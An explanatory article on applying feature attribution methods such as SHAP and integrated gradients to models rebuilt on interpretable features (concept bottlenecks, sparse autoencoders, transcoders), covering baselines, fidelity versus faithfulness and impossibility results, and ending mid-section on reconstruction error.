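# Feature attribution on models rebuilt from interpretable features

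## How a model is rebuilt on interpretable features and then explained

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts are usually the pixels of a photograph or the tokens of a text (words and fragments of words). Researchers can also apply the same methods to features that a person can name, such as "yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird. An ordinary neural network has no variable labelled "yellow belly", so they must first re-express all or part of the network in terms of such features.

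The procedure has four steps. A small classifier that gives bird photographs a score for "goldfinch" is enough to illustrate them.

1. Choose the features. They can be a list written in advance, here "yellow belly", "black crown" and "long beak", or a dictionary that an algorithm learns and people label afterwards.
2. Express the model in those features. The result is a rebuilt model, which computes its output wholly or partly from them. The trained network whose behaviour one wants to explain is the original model.
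3. Run an attribution tool over the features. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others, and integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path. Both measure a feature against a baseline, a reference value such as zero or the feature's mean.
4. Draw a conclusion about a model, for instance that the classifier chose "goldfinch" mainly because of the yellow belly.

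*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a group of image-explanation methods fits this scheme. The methods find concepts using versions of dictionary learning, then rank those concepts using ordinary attribution, applied to concepts instead of pixels.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. An attribution tool's results apply to the particular function it evaluates, but an analyst may have run the tool on the rebuilt model while wanting to know about the original.

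### Why pixels, tokens and neurons make poor units

Suppose a pixel heatmap for "goldfinch" highlights the bird's head. The network may have responded to the black crown, the shape of the beak, or the edge between head and sky, and the heatmap fits all of these. Fel and colleagues describe this as having the "where" without the "what", and cite several user studies in which people got little from such maps. Token scores have a similar problem, since a high score on the word "bank" doesn't show whether the model took it for a lender or the side of a river. More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that input attribution can show which inputs matter without showing how the network represents and uses them across its layers.

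Individual neurons have the advantage of being inside the network, but many respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions, so that each neuron takes part in many features. However, Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven in large language models and that such mixed neurons can arise without it.

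Researchers disagree about how bad neurons are as units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 learned features and leftover terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, replied that such comparisons had counted neurons in the wrong place. Working with Llama 3.1 8B, they looked inside its MLP layers (the blocks that process each token position separately) instead of at those layers' outputs. This cut the number of neurons they needed by a factor of about 100, and with a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave a nearly complete account of the same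 kind of task. That result weakens the claim that neurons are too diffuse to be useful units. But the reason for rebuilding a model on features is to have units that people can name, and it is still unclear whether a person could name each of the 200 neurons.

### Concept bottlenecks, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named concepts first and computes its output from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote it as

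$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where the network $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores and the head $f$ turns the scores into an answer. Take a photograph for which $g$ produces 0.9 for yellow belly, 0.8 for black crown and 0.1 for long beak. A linear head with weights 2, 1.5 and −1 gives "goldfinch" a score of 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.9. A user can also overwrite a concept: with black crown set to 0, the score falls to 1.7.

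Koh and colleagues built a full-size version on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts and a single linear layer as the head. They trained it in three ways. In "independent" training, the head learns from the true concept labels. In "sequential" training, it learns from the scores that $g$ predicts. In "joint" training, $g$ and $f$ learn together from a weighted sum of the concept and species losses. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network trained without concepts.

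*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that the usual version of this benchmark assigns concept labels by majority vote within a species. Every goldfinch is therefore labeled yellow-bellied, even in a photograph taken from behind.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It takes an activation vector $h$, the numbers at one layer of a trained network, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the usual form, here with $z$ for the feature activations:

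$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, giving the activations $z$. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. The error term, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, is whatever the reconstruction misses.

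Suppose the bird classifier has a layer with only two neurons, and the directions for yellow belly, black crown and long beak are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron rises for both yellow bellies and long beaks, so we can't distinguish them from its value alone. The goldfinch photograph produces $h$ = (0.9, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, subtracts 0.1 and sets negative results to 0, the features are 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The reconstruction is then (0.8, 0.7), and the error term is (0.1, 0.1).

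The features in a real SAE have no names, so people or other models infer names from the inputs that activate each feature most. These names can be wrong before any attribution starts. A public catalogue described one learned feature in the language model Qwen3-4b as a detector of negative contractions ending in "n't". When Han and colleagues tested the feature, it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the results supported only the narrower description "can't". They also report that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns.

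A transcoder looks almost the same and learns something different. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input of an MLP layer and train it to predict that layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(h) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

An SAE thus describes the contents of a layer, while a transcoder provides a replacement for the layer's computation. Suppose the next layer of the bird network writes a "goldfinch" signal only when belly and crown occur together. One transcoder feature could capture this by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. Its activation is 0.7 on the photograph above and 0 on a bird with $h$ = (0.9, 0), which has a yellow belly but no crown. An SAE trained on the layer's output could find the goldfinch direction, but it would not provide a rule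 for when the signal appears.

### When the rebuilt model is the one in use

The conclusions an attribution supports depend on how the rebuilt model relates to the original. In the simplest case, somebody deploys the bottleneck model itself. The attribution tool then perturbs or differentiates the head $f$, with the concept scores as its inputs. For the linear head above and a baseline of zero, it returns 1.8, 1.2 and −0.1. These numbers need only be accurate for the deployed model, and they are no evidence about a standard network trained on the same photographs. The two models have different error rates, so they must disagree on some birds.

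Researchers disagree about how much checking such a model still needs. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, hold that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to test one against the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had warned that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying. Kumar and Ahuja are right about the step from scores to answer, because the head that explains the answer also computes it. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies to $g$, the opaque network that produces the scores. An attribution of 1.8 to the yellow-belly score is exact, but the score itself may depend on the background foliage.

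Koh and colleagues state that overwriting a concept score shows only what the model would then predict, not what would happen if the bird itself were different.

### When features go inside the original

In the next arrangement the original keeps running, and the features sit at one or more points within it. Marks and colleagues do this by writing each activation vector as its SAE reconstruction plus the error term. They then treat both as parts of the model's own computation. If $G$ stands for all the layers after that point, the tool perturbs or differentiates

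$$F(z) = G(W_d z + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon)$$

with respect to the features $z$, while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Before any edit, this is exactly the original's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same construction and computes the error term on the unedited input for that reason.

Suppose the later layers of the bird network compute $2h_1 + 1.5h_2$, and the goldfinch score is 3.0. Yellow belly contributes 1.6, black crown 1.05, and the error term 0.35. The two features account for most of the score, but more than a tenth comes from the error term, which doesn't correspond to any named feature.

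The analyst can check these numbers by intervening on the features. Ablation removes a feature during a forward pass, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the change in the output. Ablating the black crown feature lowers the score to 1.95. Steering adds to a feature's activation instead. Attribution and ablation agree in this toy network because everything after the SAE is linear, but they may disagree in real networks.

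Some methods leave the error term out. Fel and colleagues pass only the reconstruction to the later layers, so in the bird example the tool would start from a score of 2.65 instead of 3.0. The size of the error varies widely. Marks and colleagues put their SAE errors at 1–15% of the variance in the activations. With non-negative matrix factorisation, the concept-finding method that Fel and colleagues preferred, the relative reconstruction error on the image network ResNet-50 was 0.57. If the later layers are nonlinear, their derivatives at the reconstruction can differ from those at the true activation.

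Even when the error term makes the rebuilt model's outputs match the original's, the attribution method may change the derivatives, so matching outputs don't guarantee an accurate explanation. For example, the improved method of Arora and colleagues keeps the model's forward pass but replaces its nonlinear operations with linear ones when computing gradients. They therefore ran their final tests on the unmodified model.

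An attribution of this kind is true of the original model only if the tool's number predicts what an intervention does. The intervention must also be fair. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may disturb other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any the network normally has, where its behaviour means little. The feature's label must also be right, because an attribution that is true of a direction can't be taken as true of black crowns if "black crown" is the wrong label for that direction.

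### When a separate model stands in for the original

The remaining arrangement is to fit a new model, either to imitate the original's outputs or to predict a label from its features. A common choice is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations or features. For example, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran film-review sentences through the language model GPT-2 Small, extracted 32,768 SAE features at layer 7, and trained probes to predict whether a review was positive. The linear probe was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain the probe's score.

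Here the attribution tool was applied to the probe, and GPT-2 only supplied the features. GPT-2's later layers might ignore a feature that the probe weights heavily, because the probe was trained only to predict the correct labels. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore tested the attributions separately by ablating and steering features inside GPT-2 and measuring how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

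*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) takes a frozen, trained network, projects its activations onto concept directions, and fits a new interpretable head. If a bird-watching service deploys the resulting post-hoc CBM, an attribution over belly, crown and beak describes the model in use, but if the service keeps the old network and uses the new head only for explanations, the same attribution describes a stand-in. One variant, which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out in formulas, gives the head the raw activations alongside the concept scores, which preserves accuracy but lets information bypass the concepts.

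Transcoders are a mixed case because replacing one layer of the bird network with a transcoder leaves the other layers unchanged, but every derivative that passes through the replaced layer uses the transcoder's derivative instead of the original layer's.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Two kinds of agreement matter when a rebuilt model stands in for the original. Fidelity is agreement between the outputs of the two models on stated inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) includes the choice of inputs in the definition and distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. For example, a rebuilt model that recognises every goldfinch has poor fidelity to an original that misses half of them. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and how the original computes its output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation,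 and want researchers to report faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of as a yes or no.

A stand-in model can have high fidelity to the original without being faithful to it. Suppose yellow bellies and black crowns always occur together in a set of photographs, and the original relies only on the crown while the stand-in relies only on the belly. Their outputs match on every photograph, and SHAP on the stand-in gives the belly all the credit, yet ablating the belly feature in the original changes nothing. Inferring a matching mechanism from matching outputs requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They found that much existing work relies on this assumption and left its validity open. It is false on this set of photographs, and the two models' outputs would differ on a picture of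 a yellow-bellied bird without a black crown.

The literature does not consistently distinguish "faithfulness" from "fidelity". Kumar and Ahuja measure "faithfulness" as the gap between a surrogate's outputs and the model's, which is fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a metric named "Output Faithfulness" under "Fidelity". Dunefsky and colleagues use both words for how little a language model's prediction loss rises when a transcoder replaces one of its layers.

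Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, use "faithfulness" differently, to mean the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside a chosen group of units is set to its average value. This test intervenes on the original model, so it provides stronger evidence than matching outputs from a separate model. But it tests whether the group is sufficient as a whole, and a group can pass even if the numbers assigned to its individual features are wrong.

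## What the attribution tools compute over features, and when they are exact

Attribution tools compute how much each feature in a group contributes, which testing the group as a whole doesn't show. Their formulas need only a function, an input and usually a baseline, so Fel and colleagues could apply them to concepts as well as pixels.

Below, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$ stands for the features of the input being explained and $z'$ for the baseline. $F$ is the function that maps the features to an output, which may be a single linear layer or all the remaining layers of a network.

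### The formulas

The cheapest tool, gradient times input, multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = z_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(z).$$

This formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero. For any other baseline $z'_i$, $z_i - z'_i$ replaces $z_i$, and attribution patching uses that version as a fast estimate of the effect of ablation. The method's weakness is that it depends on the slope at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $F(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $z = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero even though it alone produced the output.

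Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (z_i - z'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(z' + \alpha (z - z')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the feature's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to $F(z) - F(z')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

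Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output falls:

$$\phi_i = F(z) - F(z_1, \dots, z'_i, \dots, z_k).$$

This is single-feature ablation, applied to $F$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k - |S| - 1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

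The same number comes from adding the features one at a time in a random order, recording how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added, and averaging over all possible orders. The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. In the simplest version, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Baseline Shapley, an absent feature takes its baseline value. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), averages the output over the values that absent features take in the data. Since $k$ features have $2^k$ subsets, the sum can't be computed directly for an SAE with 32,768 features. Software has to sample subsets unless $F$ has a form that allows a shortcut.

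Sobol indices measure variance instead of change. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, use them to rank the concepts in text classifiers. They multiply each feature by a random mask $M_i$ between 0 and 1, and compute

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}\big(F(z \odot M) \mid M_{\sim i}\big)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(F(z \odot M)\big)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $M_{\sim i}$ means all the masks except $M_i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every mask but one is fixed. The index includes feature $i$'s interactions with other features. But a ratio of variances can't be negative, so the index doesn't show whether a concept pushed the output up or down.

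### Why the tools agree on a linear head

Suppose the head is linear, $F(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$. The derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. Setting feature $i$ to its baseline lowers the output by $w_i(z_i - z'_i)$, whatever values the other features have. Adding it to any subset raises the output by the same amount, and so does the average over subsets. Integrated gradients, Baseline Shapley, occlusion and gradient times difference from baseline therefore all give

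$$\phi_i = w_i (z_i - z'_i).$$

For SHAP with independent features, the baseline is each feature's mean, and Lundberg and Lee give the result as $w_i(z_i - \mathbb{E}[z_i])$. (They give the leftover constant as $b$, which is right only if the means contribute nothing. In general it is the average output.)

The agreement requires the tools to share a baseline, and the choice matters a good deal. Here is the goldfinch head again, with invented mean scores:

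| Feature | Weight | Score | Mean score | Attribution from zero | Attribution from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Black crown | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Long beak | −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

With a baseline of zero, the belly matters most and the beak counts slightly against "goldfinch". With the mean as the baseline, the crown matters most and the beak counts in favour, because this bird's beak score is lower than usual. Both sets of attributions are exact, but the first adds up to the whole score of 2.9, while the second adds up to 2.0, the amount by which this bird's score exceeds the 0.9 of an average photograph. An analyst who runs gradient times input and SHAP with their default settings may see this difference and wrongly conclude that one of the tools has failed.

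### The optimality theorem for the last layer

In a related result, Fel and colleagues prove that four attribution methods get the best possible result on three tests of concept importance when the concepts are taken from the penultimate layer. The methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks. The first test, C-Deletion, sets the concepts to zero, starting with the highest ranked, and measures how fast the class score falls. C-Insertion starts with every concept at zero and restores them in the same order. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and correlates each group's total attribution with the drop in score.

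Only one linear layer remains between the concepts and the class score, so each concept's contribution is independent of the others. If concept $i$ has coefficient $z_i$ and direction $V_i$ in activation space, and $W$ holds the class weights, the concept adds $z_i V_i^\top W$ to the score. Removing a group of concepts therefore lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, which makes the correlation in C-μFidelity exactly 1. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, makes the score fall as fast as possible. In the goldfinch example, that order takes the score from 2.9 to 1.1, then −0.1, then 0. Removing the crown first would lower it only to 1.7 after one step.

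The theorem extends to any method that ranks concepts by these contributions. SHAP isn't on the list, but it qualifies when the baseline is zero because it then gives the same values. Sobol indices don't qualify in general. On a linear head, concept $i$'s index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, so the goldfinch's indices are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.002. If the long beak had contributed −2 instead of −0.1, it would have the highest index. Deleting it first would then raise the score from 1 to 3, whereas a deletion test favors rankings that lower the score quickly.

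*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) relies on this theorem in choosing gradient times input for its text classifiers. However, the theorem applies only to the class score. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is nonlinear, so small changes in activations can shift the probabilities disproportionately. The theorem also describes the model that runs on reconstructed activations rather than the original model. Bhusal and colleagues took images that the image network ResNet-34 classified perfectly and replaced its activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, a method that finds concepts by matrix factorisation. Accuracy for the class "Train" fell to 40%, so an attribution could be optimal for the reconstructed scores and still explain a model that misclassifies most of the train images.

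### Features that need each other, and features that duplicate each other

When the features interact, the tools give different answers even with the same baseline. Take two features $c_1$ and $c_2$, both equal to 1, with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley | Ablating one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1 + c_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
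| $c_1 \cdot c_2$ | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| $\max(c_1, c_2)$ | undefined | undefined | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The product $c_1 c_2$ acts as a logical AND, like a "goldfinch" signal that needs both a yellow belly and a black crown. When both features are 1, the output is 1. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, so ablation attributes 1 to each feature, and the attributions sum to twice the output. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, the average of the 0 it contributes when added first and the 1 it contributes when added second. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 0.5, because the slope for $c_1$ is the current value of $c_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5.

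Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because the product is multilinear, or linear in each feature when the others are fixed. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) discusses this link between the two methods. They disagree on the transcoder feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ from the bird network, which also acts as an AND. At (0.9, 0.8) its output is 0.7. Shapley gives 0.35 to each neuron, integrated gradients gives about 0.37 and 0.33, and ablation gives 0.7 to each. Gradient times input gives 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to more than twice the output, because the formula leaves out the threshold.

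The maximum is a logical OR, so ablating either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and ablation gives both 0. Shapley gives each 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the output by 1. The maximum has no derivative where its inputs are equal, and they are equal along the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the result of a gradient method depends on how the software breaks ties. Lowering $c_2$ to 0.9 removes the tie, and integrated gradients then gives all the credit to $c_1$, while the Shapley values change only slightly, to 0.55 and 0.45. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar difference for the minimum of two inputs, and regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

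The OR case matters for learned dictionaries because an SAE may divide one concept among several features. Suppose it learns "yellow belly in sunlight" and "yellow belly in shade", both are active on a photograph with dappled light, and either one is enough to produce the full response in later layers. Ablating them one at a time would suggest that the belly is irrelevant, even though ablating both together would remove the whole effect.

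Shapley values avoid the false zero, but they divide the concept's credit among its pieces. A concept worth 1 that is spread over three interchangeable features appears as three scores of 0.33, each ranking below an undivided concept worth 0.4. Adding up the scores by concept fixes the ranking, but the analyst must first know which features belong together. If the later layers only add the features, splitting harms neither method, because the pieces' contributions sum to the right total.

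I would not call either answer for AND and OR an error. Ablation measures what the output would lose without the feature, while Shapley values divide an output among the features that jointly produced it. Mistakes arise when someone interprets an ablation score as a Shapley value, or the reverse.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should represent the absence of whatever the feature stands for. For pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, and they recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero.

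Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE feature because the feature is inactive on most inputs. But with this baseline, every inactive feature gets an attribution of zero, whatever its weight, so the attributions don't show what would happen if someone switched one on by steering.

A concept score of zero may not mean that the concept is absent. If the bottleneck passes probabilities to the head, a 0 for "yellow belly" means that the predicted probability of one is zero. If it passes logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid converts into probabilities, a 0 means a probability of one half. For a belly logit of 2.2 (a probability of 0.9) with a weight of 2, the attribution is 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 against a baseline of 0, but 2 × 5.2 = 10.4 against a baseline of −3, a value that does amount to "absent".

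A mean baseline is suited to explaining why an output differs from a typical one, but it may not match any real input. If yellow belly is scored 1 for half the birds and 0 for the rest, the mean is 0.5, a score no bird has. With a nonlinear head, the output at the mean input can also differ from the mean output. For example, if the head multiplies the belly and crown scores, and both are 1 in half the photographs and both are 0 in the rest, the mean output is 0.5 but the output at the mean input is 0.25.

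### Correlated features and inputs that never occur

SHAP has two versions, which differ in how they fill in absent features. The interventional version draws their values from the data without regard to the features that are present, while the observational version draws them from their distribution conditional on the values of the present features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but assumed independent features to compute it, which yields the interventional version. The two versions are the same when the features are independent.

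Interventional and observational SHAP give different results on the photographs where belly and crown always occur together. Suppose the head uses only the belly, $F = c_1$, half the birds have both features, and the bird to be explained is one of them. The head's output for this bird is 1, and its average output is 0.5. Interventional SHAP gives the belly 0.5 and the crown 0. Observational SHAP gives each feature 0.25 because a black crown implies a yellow belly, so the crown gets half the credit even though the head never uses it.

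The linear-head equality therefore fails for observational SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where every feature has mean 0 and the input is (1, 1, 1). Interventional SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, observational SHAP gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

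The same thing happens on real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Observational SHAP still credited body mass index, because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and observational SHAP credited the other seven too.

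Chen and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP for learning about the model and observational SHAP for learning about the world. With a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the mean, and the predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features with interventional SHAP. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same recommendation, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy.

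For a rebuilt model, the interventional version seems the better choice because the aim is to find which features a particular function uses. The observational version is also hard to estimate for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no two examples share an exact feature value, conditioning on exact matches in the training data gives every feature the same attribution. Concept scores and SAE activations are continuous, so the observational version would need smoothing, and the attributions would depend on the amount of smoothing.

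The interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a yellow belly without a black crown. Hama and colleagues share Kumar and Ahuja's worry that the output on such inputs may mean little. A linear head extrapolates predictably, so the calculation still works. But the data can't determine how training divides the weight between two features that always match, and SHAP would report any division exactly. With many nonlinear layers after the features, the output on an unfamiliar combination could be almost anything. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because its path passes through points where every active feature is at, for example, a tenth of its normal strength.

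### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution may reveal nothing about how a model responds to small changes in a feature. The main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" has the meaning given above, with an average over baselines if there are several. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

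The setting is a choice between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the output or would lower it. An analyst sees only the attribution and must pick one. Specificity is the worst-case probability of picking the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

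A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so completeness forces the attribution to equal $F(1) - F(0)$. The function $F(z) = z$ gets an attribution of 1, and raising $z$ raises the output. A function that rises as $2z$ up to $z = 2/3$ and then falls as $2 - z$ also gets an attribution of 1, but raising $z$ at the input lowers the output. The attribution depends on the function's behavior all the way back to the baseline, which can hide its behavior near the input.

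The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear heads are not, because their slope near the input fixes their slope everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly. The theorem therefore does not apply to the linear heads on which Fel and colleagues' result depends, but it can apply to features in the middle of a network, where many nonlinear layers follow.

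Even on a linear head, an attribution and its weight can differ in sign. The long beak feature above has a weight of −1, but its attribution from the mean baseline is +0.3. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline, 0.1 − 0.4, recovers the weight, unless the difference is zero.

A nonlinear head can have this problem even if it is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions $az^n - z$, where $n$ is a fixed power of at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. This class is too small for the main theorem to apply, but at $z = 1$, for a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution still differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no concepts, because they can't change by small amounts. They can only flip, and the AND and OR examples show how far an attribution can be from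 the effect of a flip.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered locally. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image features were single pixels, so the results don't show how the methods would do on concepts. The tests also used only small changes, and neither they nor the theorem covers ablation, which moves a feature all the way to its baseline.

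For small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the feature at different values. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, finding over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the input. This takes little computation when $F$ is a linear or other small head, but when $F$ is the remaining half of a language model and there are tens of thousands of features, it takes so much that researchers use gradients instead.

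## Measuring how closely a rebuilt model matches the original

Two models can give the same output on every available input and still have opposite attributions. In the earlier example, the original model relies only on the black crown and the rebuilt model relies only on the yellow belly. Each model's "goldfinch" output is 1 when its own feature is present and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 100 bird photographs show both features and the other 50 show neither, the models' outputs are identical on all 100 and fidelity is perfect. But with a baseline of zero, the attributions for a bird with both features are 1 for the crown and 0 for the belly in the original, and the reverse in the rebuilt model.

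Only inputs outside the set can separate the two models. If someone deletes the crown feature, for example, the original's output falls to 0 and the rebuilt model's stays at 1. What a measure of agreement can detect therefore depends on what it compares and on which inputs. The common measures, roughly from the weakest to the strictest, are:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
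| Fraction of variance unexplained | Activations and their reconstructions | Small errors that matter to later layers |
| Top-1 agreement | The most probable output | Confidence, and every other output |
| KL divergence | All output probabilities | Different mechanisms with the same outputs |
| Agreement under intervention | Changes in output after an edit | Differences that only other edits reveal |
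| Agreement on shifted data | Outputs on unfamiliar kinds of input | Differences on kinds nobody tried |

### Reconstruction error

The usual first check on an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$ and $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than always predicting the mean. Values above 1 are possible too, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out.

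If the FVU is 0, the later layers receive the same numbers as in the original model, so the outputs match. A small FVU above 0 doesn't guarantee similar outputs, because the FVU weights each direction by its variance and doesn't account for how much the later layers use it. Suppose 99% of the variance in a layer lies along a brightness direction that the later layers don't use, and 1% lies along a crown direction that they need to recognise a goldfinch. A reconstruction that keeps the brightness direction and loses the crown direction has an FVU of 0.01, but the network can no longer recognise the goldfinch.

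Language models come close to this case. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). The cause is massive activations, a few extremely large values at a few token positions. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

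$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

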